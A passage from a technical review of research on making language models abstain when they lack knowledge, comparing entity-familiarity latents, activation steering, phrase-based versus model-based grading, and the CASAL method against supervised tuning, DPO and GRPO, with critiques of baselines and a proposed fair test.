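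Che and Li also compared common and rare names for the same entity. Across 500 pairs of names, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F" for a video game, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. The known-entity latent was also higher for the common names. If it caused the gain, copying its value into the prompt with the rare name should have improved the answers, but accuracy changed by −0.2 points. Copying the whole activation at the same token raised accuracy by 10.6 points. The information that helped Gemma answer was therefore in the activation at that token, but not in this latent.

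Natural-sized edits at one token can have a sizable effect, so using such edits doesn't by itself explain these weak results. As a control, Che and Li built a direction from prompts that told Gemma either to answer or to refuse. At one token, they set the activation's position along that direction to the average for the "refuse" prompts, which raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts.

### How the grader changes the result

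Ferrando and colleagues counted abstentions by searching replies for set phrases, a method that can overcount them when the model is steered. Che and Li compared it, on replies from their own experiments, with a language model that judged each reply's meaning. Without steering, the two counts were close, at 130 abstentions from the phrase search and 132 from the language model. With steering, the phrase search gave an abstention rate of 92.3%, compared with 79.0% from the language model.

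The language model labelled a reply as an answer if it contained any substantive answer, even alongside an admission of uncertainty. Its balanced accuracy for abstention was 94% on 574 replies that two people had also labelled. The discrepancy probably comes from replies that open with an apology and then answer.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found this in Qwen3-1.7B. The model usually begins an abstention with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei trained a probe to separate upcoming abstentions from wrong answers, then added the probe's direction once, at the last token of the prompt. The table covers 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly.

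| Push, relative to the length of the activation vector | Replies with a typical opening word | Replies judged to be abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

Under the strongest steering, every reply opened like an abstention, but most went on to answer the question. Making the model start with the same words, without changing its activations, also produced abstention about a third of the time. Steering seems to select the opening word, and the model then continues the sentence as it would after any such opening.

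On 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, the strongest steering left 53% of the replies correct and made 33%, or ten replies, wrong. On the 30 questions it had answered wrongly, the same steering turned nine answers into abstentions. The model therefore gave about as many false answers across the 60 questions as before.

Kazei also steered with a single latent and with a direction optimised to produce the opening words. The three directions were between 50 and 81 degrees apart, yet they had nearly the same effect. So successful steering along one of them can't show that the model itself uses that direction.

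In Gemma 2 2B, pushes of 0.31 and 0.92 times the vector's length turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers, respectively, into responses judged to be abstentions, compared with 3% to 20% for two random directions. Gemma can therefore be steered with smaller pushes than Ferrando and colleagues used. But a push shorter than the vector can still move the vector far outside its natural range along one direction, so this is evidence only that steering can control abstention, not that it acts through the model's own signal of not knowing.

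Phrase matching can also undercount abstentions. Moon found that a search for set phrases would miss nearly every abstention by some small models.

### Opposite results in Llama and Gemma

A single latent may not capture everything a model represents about unfamiliar names. Che and Li therefore repeated the tests using the difference in means between known and unknown entities, again at the end of the name. The table shows the share of questions declined before and after each edit.

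| Signal | Known entities, unknown value installed | Unknown entities, known value copied in | Gap installed | Gap removed | Effect rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 30% → 34% | 58% → 56% | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 30% → 32% | 58% → 53% | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |
| Difference in means, Gemma 2 2B | 30% → 38% | 58% → 41% | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
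| Difference in means, Llama 3.1 8B | 30% → 70% | 75% → 72% | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

Setting one direction at one token to the value it naturally takes for unknown entities was almost enough to make Llama treat known entities as unknown. But Llama kept declining questions about unknown entities when the direction was set to its value for known ones. In Gemma, removing the signal of not knowing closed more than half of the gap between known and unknown entities, while adding it had a much weaker effect.

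Redundancy could explain the first two results for Llama. If several signals can each trigger abstention, adding one is enough, but removing one leaves the others in place. Gemma's results would fit a model that needs several signals together. But if Llama's signals are redundant, restoring the direction should also have easily reversed the effect of the earlier edit. That edit lowered abstention from 75% to 62%, and restoring the direction raised it only to 66%. Some of the edit's effect must have bypassed the direction or interfered with how later layers respond to it.

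Che and Li also applied the tests to grammar, where they expected a positive result. Pythia-70M, a very small model, has to prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". They edited 147 latents that earlier researchers had linked to this choice, at six points in the model. Installation transferred 0.95 of the natural difference, removal eliminated 0.95, and rescue reversed 0.88 of the earlier edit's effect. The tests can evidently detect a signal that a model uses. The comparison with abstention is uneven, though, because the grammar tests edited 147 latents and the abstention tests edited only one.

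The grammar test also showed that the editing method matters, because many different changes to the residual stream produce the same latent values in the sparse autoencoder. Another method of setting the latents matched the target values more closely, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers take the residual stream itself as input, so an edit can produce the exact target latent values and still be a poor imitation of what the model does.

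### What a test at one token can miss

The main reply to the weak removal results is that a model may represent ignorance at many tokens and layers, not only at the name's last token. Later layers can also restore what an edit removes, as earlier research on deleted attention heads found.

Che and Li's own control supports this objection. When they set the direction for refusing on instruction to zero at one token, refusals fell by 5 points, compared with 45 when they removed it at every layer and token. A test at one token would therefore have missed about nine-tenths of the effect.

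Gemma abstained far less often after Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction from its weights. This is still the best evidence that the model depends on something along that direction, but it doesn't show that the latent's natural values are responsible.

A better test would combine the strengths of both studies. For each question about an unknown entity, it would set the latent at every token to its usual value for known entities. It would then compare the result with equally large edits along random directions, grading replies by their meaning. If only the latent edit sharply reduced abstention, Gemma's abstention would depend on the latent in a way that the single-token test missed. If the latent edit hardly changed abstention, the effect of editing the weights probably came from other information along the same direction.

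### Detecting invented names

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked whether detecting questions about invented things provides a way to steer a model. They tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 such questions, such as one about the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. But when they steered along the difference between the groups' means, Gemma abstained less often and invented more answers. They think this direction had picked up features of the prompts' structure.

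They then built two directions from the model's output weights, which contain a vector for every token in the vocabulary. An activation that points along a token's vector makes that token more likely. The abstention direction was the average vector for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", minus the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". The detection direction contrasted cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", with confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris", and it separated invented from real things perfectly.

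The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12, or an angle of about 83 degrees. This overlap is small but larger than chance. Some of it may come from how the directions were constructed, because both add "I" and subtract "The". The difference in means had a cosine similarity of −0.06 with the abstention direction.

To bridge this gap, Galeone and colleagues rotated the detection direction 15 degrees toward the abstention direction:

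new direction = cos 15° × detection + sin 15° × the part of abstention perpendicular to detection

The weights are about 0.97 and 0.26, so the result is still mostly the detection direction. They steered with it on a harder set of questions:

| Questions | Declined without steering | Declined with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names | 12 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Subtler inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora | 4 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

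On 55 questions about real things, steering reduced the number of correct answers by one. That loss is well worth 24 more appropriate abstentions, but it is unclear how much the rotation contributed, because the harder test included no run with the unrotated detection direction. In an earlier trial on 20 invented things, Gemma declined 12 without steering, 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 after the rotation. In a trial this small, the difference between 17 and 18 could be chance.

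The questions also limit the result because names such as Norlandia and Karvistan look invented, so a probe that detects them perfectly may be responding to their spelling as well as their familiarity. The probe also separated obscure real entities from common ones, which suggests that spelling isn't the whole explanation. These comparisons don't test whether Gemma can give a particular fact about a familiar entity.

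Galeone and colleagues conclude that a small angle isn't a test of whether steering will work. Llama 3.2 1B had nearly the same geometry, with a similarity of 0.20, but declined every question about invented things. The researchers also studied whether Gemma puts special formatting marks around computer-readable output. That behaviour was very easy to steer, even though a difference in means for it was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled it.

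They also found almost identical similarities before and after Gemma's instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200), and take this as evidence that the gap comes from pretraining. But both directions come only from the output weights, so the result shows that tuning barely changed those weights. It doesn't show how tuning changed the activations that feed into them.

### A familiarity direction that does steer

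*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides the clearest case of a direction that controls abstention but differs from the abstention direction. Brzezinka asked Gemma-4-12B about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented Polish athletes. The familiarity direction was the difference in means between the famous names and the rest, and its cosine similarity with a separate abstention direction was −0.14.

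Pushing the model's activations away from familiarity raised abstention on famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them toward familiarity lowered abstention on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies. The pushes were about 39% and 13% of the activation's length, far below the strength that Ferrando and colleagues used. Pushes of the same size in random directions never produced an abstention and often turned the replies into nonsense. Brzezinka counted abstentions by looking for set phrases, but when another model checked 60 replies, it agreed 95% of the time.

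Brzezinka acknowledges that this shows the direction can change whether the model abstains, but not whether the model normally uses it. The experiment edited every token, including those the model was writing, and tested the direction on the same athletes used to build it. Random directions are also a weak comparison when they ruin the text. The comparison shows that the familiarity direction is special in some way, but another meaningful direction might have the same effect.

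A model can have a signal of not knowing that doesn't affect whether it declines. Probes could also tell real from invented names in the study's other model families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, but the largest model in each family gave 1,600 replies without declining once. Gemma's abstention depended on more than familiarity. The model declined in 52% to 64% of its replies about real people but only 3% of those about cities, which suggests that its training made it especially cautious about biographies.

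### Removing latents can increase false answers

Steering can also have a large effect because it damages the model. In the ICML 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search for entity latents in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger reasoning model. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81, about as well as a difference in means (0.86) or a trained probe (0.89). But steering with it didn't make the model's abstentions match its knowledge any better.

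Removing 200 latents at once, 0.3% of the total, raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced correct ones from 8% to zero, as judged by another model. Removing these latents also had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than removing random ones, which on its own suggested that they control abstention. Vicentino concludes that the removal induced false answers and that a larger effect than a random control is not enough evidence of better calibration.

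Even before the removal, the model correctly answered only 8% of questions about entities classed as known, so either the questions were very hard or the labels were unreliable. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to check an intervention than about how much knowledge the removal destroyed.

### Which results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, steered seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters along directions that separated right from wrong answers. None of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength corrected any wrong answers on TriviaQA. But they counted only correct answers as successes, so an "I don't know" would have counted as a failure. A fixed direction can make a model decline any question even though it can't supply thousands of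 different missing facts. Roy and colleagues also edited only one layer at one token, and suggest that a broader intervention might have worked.

Che and Li reproduced the published latents' steering effect on Gemma, but they dispute the inference that Gemma's ordinary abstentions work the same way. Brzezinka's results are compatible with the angles that Galeone and colleagues measured, but they show that a nearly perpendicular direction can still control abstention.

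The two studies of the difference in means in Gemma 2 2B are harder to reconcile. Abstention rose by 7 points when Che and Li installed the value for unknown entities and fell by 17 when they removed it. But abstention also fell when Galeone and colleagues pushed the same model toward its average activation for invented things. Che and Li read activations at the end of a real entity's name and kept to natural values, while Galeone and colleagues read them at the end of a prompt about invented things and added a fixed push. Either difference could reverse the effect.

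The conflict could also come from how researchers choose their questions. Itai and colleagues found that directions built from pairs of prompts differing only in the decisive phrase steered better, even at small strengths, and Galeone and colleagues suspect that prompt structure contaminated their own directions. Building a direction from such pairs and testing it on both sets of questions would show whether the prompts are the cause. Better steering would still be evidence only that the direction controls whether the model declines, so the new direction would also need the installation and removal tests.

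Studies also disagree about what models do by default. In Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model declines by default, and recognising a name suppresses this. Kazei found the reverse in Qwen3-1.7B, which usually tried to answer questions about obscure facts from before its training data ended. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions named a year. A search through 32,768 latents found several that marked abstentions and none that marked false answers in general. The account of Claude may still be right, but it can't hold for language models in general. In Qwen, a direction that produces abstention may reflect a tendency to hedge about recent events more than a signal of not knowing.

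## Steering trained into the weights, compared with fine-tuning

Ordinary steering has to be applied every time a model runs. CASAL (contrastive activation steering for amortized learning) trains the effect into the weights instead, so the finished model needs no separate steering step. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025; published at ICLR 2026) developed the method at Meta and compared it with supervised tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and GRPO. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), most studies compare steering with other forms of steering or with prompts, and few with fine-tuning.

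### How CASAL works

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method has five steps:

1. The model answers each training question ten times to sort the questions into known and unknown. CASAL drops those with four to six right answers.
2. A program records each question's activation after layer 16 of 32 and calculates the difference in means between unknown and known questions.
3. The program sets a target activation for each question. For an unknown question, the target is the recorded activation plus four times the difference. For a known question, it is the recorded activation minus four times the difference.
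4. The program copies one weight matrix from layer 16 and trains the copy to bring the layer's output closer to the targets. It minimises the average squared distance to the target over unknown questions plus the same average over known ones.
5. The trained matrix replaces the original.

If the average known question lies at 0 along the direction and the average unknown question at 1, the targets average −4 and 5, so the gap between the groups grows from 1 to 9.

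The labels determine which way each question moves during training, but a new question has no label. The trained layer has to infer the right move from the activation. When several questions look alike to the layer, squared error is lowest if it moves them all by the average of their target shifts. If a share *q* of them are unknown, counting the two groups as equally large, the best shift is

4 × (2*q* − 1) × difference

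A question that is certainly unknown gets the full push toward abstention, one with a *q* of 0.75 gets half, and one with a *q* of 0.5 gets none. CASAL therefore learns how strongly to push each question along with the push itself, whereas a fixed steering vector moves every question by the same amount. A single matrix can only approximate this rule, and the rule can't help with questions whose activations don't show whether the model knows the answer.

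The hallucination rate fell more when training separated known from unknown activations more widely. But training created that separation, so the correlation doesn't show that the signal affected whether the original model answered.

### Results on a new dataset

Yang and colleagues trained each model on TriviaQA and tested it on EntityQA, a set of questions about songs, films, cities and sports players. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming equal numbers of known and unknown questions. On the same assumption, declining at random would lose 1.9 correct answers for each wrong answer avoided.

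| Method | Hallucination rate | Known questions declined | Accuracy on known questions | Correct answers given up per wrong answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 50.7% | 12.9% | 95.8% | – |
| Supervised tuning | 23.1% | 29.8% | 80.8% | 0.54 |
| DPO | 18.3% | 22.0% | 87.4% | 0.26 |
| GRPO | 12.8% | 17.3% | 85.2% | 0.28 |
| CASAL | 11.7% | 13.8% | 95.8% | 0.00 |

On these figures CASAL removed more than three-quarters of the false answers at no cost. Supervised tuning did worst on all three measures.

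The methods' results were much closer when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Each cell below gives the share of known questions the model declined, then its accuracy on known questions.

| Method | TriviaQA | PopQA | EntityQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 7.9% / 95.8% | 18.2% / 91.1% | 8.9% / 88.6% |
| Supervised tuning | 10.0% / 92.5% | 20.3% / 82.9% | 11.1% / 85.8% |
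| DPO | 14.4% / 95.3% | 21.8% / 90.3% | 17.7% / 89.8% |
| CASAL | 7.3% / 95.3% | 19.9% / 85.1% | 6.8% / 89.9% |

On TriviaQA, CASAL and DPO were equally accurate, and supervised tuning was only 3 points behind. On PopQA, CASAL lost 6 points of accuracy and DPO lost less than 1. Within a single dataset, CASAL's main advantage over DPO was that it declined fewer known questions.

CASAL also lowered accuracy when the test questions came from a different part of the training dataset. After training on TriviaQA's Wikipedia questions, the model's hallucination rate on the web questions fell from 50.7% to 32.4%, and its accuracy on known questions fell from 95.8% to 90.1%. If there were equal numbers of known and unknown questions, the model lost about 0.3 correct answers for each wrong answer it stopped giving. On PopQA, the hallucination rate fell from 74.4% to 23.4% and accuracy fell from 91.1%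 to 84.3%. By the same calculation, the model lost about 0.13 correct answers for each wrong one it stopped giving.

In the transfer experiment, CASAL was trained only on TriviaQA but, oddly, hallucinated less on EntityQA (11.7%) than on TriviaQA (28.8%). Perhaps obscure songs and athletes are easier to recognise as unknown than the subjects of trivia questions.

Results on other kinds of model were mixed. On questions about photographs of dishes from around the world, CASAL cut the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 72% to 33%, but the model also declined more of the questions it could answer, 25% instead of 14%. Llama's general ability hardly changed, with accuracy on GSM8K, for example, going from 77.5% to 77.0%. Yang and colleagues did not test reasoning models or long answers.

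### Problems with the scoring

The untuned model's accuracy on EntityQA's known questions is 95.8% in the transfer experiment but 88.6% in the comparison within datasets. The first figure and the hallucination rate reported with it match those for TriviaQA's web questions to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. If 88.6% is right, DPO lost only about 1 point of accuracy and GRPO about 3, while CASAL gained 7. That gain would be surprising, since CASAL teaches the model no facts and reached only 89.9% on known questions when trained on EntityQA itself. It is therefore safer to compare the trained models with one another than with the untuned one.

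Yang and colleagues counted a reply to a known question as declined if it contained a set phrase such as "difficult to", and as correct if it contained the right answer. One reply could therefore count as both. CASAL's declined and correct rates add up to 109.6%, so at least 9.6% of its replies to known questions were counted as both.

A reply to an unknown question counts as an abstention if it hedges, even if it then gives a false answer. If a model began every reply with "I do not have information, but" and then answered as usual, its hallucination rate would be zero and its accuracy would not change. The problem would appear only in the share of known questions the model was counted as declining.

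The published totals limit how much this overlap could matter. The share of known questions that each model answered correctly without using any of the phrases must lie in these ranges:

| Method | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 51.0% | 70.2% |
| DPO | 65.4% | 78.0% |
| GRPO | 67.9% | 82.7% |
| CASAL | 82.0% | 86.2% |

CASAL's lead over supervised tuning and DPO survives even in the worst case, but its lead over GRPO could vanish.

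The phrase list in the paper also seems incomplete. It matches only 10 of the 40 sample replies to unknown questions, because it lacks common wordings such as "unable to verify". If Yang and colleagues had used only those phrases, CASAL's hallucination rate would probably have been far higher. Some of the sample replies also mix an abstention with a false claim. Three of the ten replies about the song "I Wanna Be a Hippy" credit it to Technotronic instead of Technohead.

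### Problems with the baselines

Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with an untuned model but did not instruct that model to answer only when certain, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a prompt could have achieved. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) included such a prompt as a baseline for supervised tuning, DPO and two related methods.

The GRPO result is hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues do not state what reward they used, and a different reward could have made their model far more or less cautious. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models that search for information, and a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining led a model trained from scratch to decline 99.9% of questions.

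The description of DPO can't be right as written. In each training pair, the preferred reply has no refusal phrase and the rejected reply has one. Training on only these pairs would teach the model never to abstain, yet the DPO model abstained far more than the untuned one. The researchers probably reversed the pairs for unknown questions, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess.

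CASAL may also have been tuned more thoroughly than the methods it was compared with. The paper reports searches over layers, steering strengths and learning rates for CASAL, but gives only one learning rate for supervised tuning and DPO. That rate, 0.0004, is high for DPO. No independent replication appears to have been published.

### The comparison with inference-time steering

Yang and colleagues also steered the original model while it ran, using contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a difference in mean activations. They tried each layer in turn. CAA and CASAL both reduced hallucinations most between layers 10 and 20. With CAA, accuracy on known questions fell from about 90% to about 10% by layer 30, while CASAL kept it at roughly 70% to 80% or more in the middle layers.

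The 10% figure overstates the difference because it comes from steering at layer 30, which nobody would choose based on its results. A fair comparison would use each method's best layer and strength.

It is also unclear which vector CAA added to known questions. If it was the vector for abstaining, accuracy should fall, because adding a fixed vector makes the model more likely to abstain on every question. If it was the vector for answering, the researchers used the labels to choose it, and new questions have no labels. In that case, adding the vector would have damaged the model's answers without making it more cautious.

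The paper gives conflicting accounts of what replaced the lost correct answers. The main text describes a large rise in the share of known questions declined in the later layers, but the figure caption gives that share as 10% to 15% throughout. If the caption is right, most of the lost answers became errors or nonsense.

CAA adds its steering vector whatever the question, while CASAL learns when to steer. The obvious comparison is therefore between CASAL and gated steering, which uses a probe on the layer 16 activations to determine whether to add the vector. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that CASAL's advantage comes entirely from treating questions differently, which a developer can also do without changing the weights.

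### What each method costs

CASAL needs little training data. With 640 examples, it matched or beat the hallucination rates that supervised tuning and DPO reached with 12,800. Hallucination rates don't count the known questions a model declines, but using fewer examples still saves a meaningful amount of work, because each question needs ten sampled answers and a reference answer.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) also found that steering worked better than fine-tuning when there was little training data. It used the same Llama model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The fine-tuned model was less truthful than the steered one at every training size, and it got worse at unrelated tasks as the number of examples grew. The result concerns truthfulness, not abstention, and the paper limits its conclusion to the small datasets typical of steering.

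Yang and colleagues also estimate that CASAL uses one-thirtieth of the computation per token of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the form of fine-tuning they used for supervised tuning and DPO. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices alongside them. CASAL trains a single matrix that contains about 1% of the model's weights.

The estimate leaves out some computation for both methods. CASAL has to run the model once to record the activations, and LoRA has to pass its training signal back through the fixed weights. For a model with *N* weights, running one token through the whole network takes about 2*N* operations, and passing the signal back takes about 2*N* more. Three rounds of training would therefore take about 12*N* operations per token with LoRA. CASAL would need about *N* to reach layer 16 and 0.18*N* to train its matrix three times, or about a tenth as many in total,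 before counting the sampled answers that both methods need for their labels. Since CASAL trains in two to five minutes on one graphics processor, the saving in data probably matters more than the saving in computation.

Developers also have to consider the cost of running each method and whether they can change the model's caution later:

| Method | Data needed | Training | Extra work per reply | Adjusting caution later |
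|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A few questions to test the wording | None | A slightly longer prompt | By rewording, with unpredictable results |
| Supervised tuning or DPO | Known and unknown questions | Moderate | None | Needs retraining |
| GRPO | Questions with reference answers | Heavy, with several new answers per question in each round | None | Needs retraining |
| Inference-time steering | Known and unknown questions | None | One vector addition and access to the activations | By changing the strength |
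| CASAL | Known and unknown questions | Light | None | Needs retraining, or possibly scaling the weight change |
| Filter on confidence | Questions to set the threshold | None, or a probe | None to several extra answers | By moving the threshold |

### Other comparisons from 2026

Training is not the only way to put steering into the weights. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, calculate the change directly for each attention head and neuron:

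change in output = strength × direction × (*k* · input)

The vector *k* makes the change largest on inputs where the component already writes most strongly along the steering direction. The strength is positive if the component's average output points in that direction, negative if it points the opposite way, and zero if it is nearly perpendicular. Steer2Edit therefore strengthens the model's existing distinctions between questions, whereas CASAL trains a layer to tell labelled questions apart.

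Steer2Edit scored 9.8% higher on truthfulness than the best steering method in the comparison, at equal performance on other tasks. Sun and colleagues did not test abstention, so the result is stronger evidence for editing individual components than for any method of teaching a model to decline.

On unanswerable questions, *Abstain-R1* (2026) compares supervised tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts that include examples. Supervised tuning made its 3-billion-parameter model decline the most unanswerable questions, but it also caused the most over-abstention among the trained versions and clearly lowered accuracy on answerable questions. Reinforcement learning gave a better balance. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA, supervised tuning made the model decline more known questions than GRPO did. *Abstain-R1* did not test steering.

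The most careful of these comparisons, by Zhang and colleagues, also leaves out steering. They proposed comparing risk at matched coverage, and they compared R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO (a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the incentive to abstain during training) with their own method, TAPS. TAPS trains a model only to answer correctly, then withholds answers below a confidence threshold. All four methods started from the same models and used the same data.

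With a probe as the source of confidence, TAPS had an average risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL, 8.1 lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 lower than UCPO. It beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about one time in eight, so the evidence that TAPS is more accurate than TruthRL is weak. TAPS has a clearer advantage in control over coverage. Moving its threshold changes its coverage, while TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

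They also compared TruthRL with filters on the original model, set to answer the same share of questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a filter based on how much repeated answers differ in meaning, and 59.5% for one based on the probability of the answer. The first filter chose which questions to decline as well as reinforcement learning did. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

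Given that result, CASAL should be compared with a filter, which Yang and colleagues did not do. CASAL trains the model to recognise what it doesn't know without teaching it any answers, so nearly all of its benefit should come from choosing which questions to decline, and a filter can do that too.

### A fair test

A fair test would give every method the same starting model, labelled questions and number of attempts to find good settings. Researchers would choose the layer, steering strength, learning rate and prompt using questions kept out of the final test. They would also publish the GRPO reward and try several values for it, because a single run could produce a model that always answers, one that always abstains, or anything in between.

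The comparison should test each trained or steered model with and without the best instruction. Hasanov and colleagues did this for steering by giving the same abstention prompt to the steered and unsteered versions. The comparison should also include a confidence filter and gated steering at CASAL's layer. If gated steering matched CASAL, the benefit would come from the gate, and training it into the weights would only make the model easier to run.

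Researchers should report the results as curves of risk against coverage. Filters and inference-time steering already produce such curves. CASAL could probably produce one too if researchers trained only the last matrix of the layer's feed-forward block, whose output is added directly to the residual stream. Adding half of the weight change would then add half of the shift at that layer, so one training run would give a range of settings. For supervised tuning, DPO and GRPO, researchers could set the filter to the same coverage as each trained model and compare their risks.

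Tests on new domains are essential, but they need a baseline that uses only the question. In PopQA, Llama could answer 508 questions about capitals and could not answer 112. For places of birth, it could answer 33 and could not answer 542. Ranking the questions by type alone, using the counts in Yang and colleagues' paper, separates those Llama could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.71. A model could do fairly well on new PopQA questions, then, by learning which types are hard. A better test would include questions about famous subjects that the model can't answer. It would also include questions the model gets right four to six times in ten, since users ask those too.

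People should check a sample of the replies from every method, because training can change how a model abstains as well as how often. Graders need a separate category for replies that decline and then answer anyway. Automatic grading of answers also needs checking. Che and Li found that their language model judge missed acceptable alternative names, so they relied mainly on matching text against a list of accepted answers.

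The test sets also need to be large. Without any editing, Gemma's abstention rate differed by 4 percentage points between two of Che and Li's samples of 400 questions. If two methods each decline about 15% of known questions, a test with 1,000 known questions per method can measure the difference to within about 3 points. CASAL and GRPO differed by 3.5 points in how often they declined known questions and by only 1.1 points in hallucination rate, so even a test of that size might not distinguish them.
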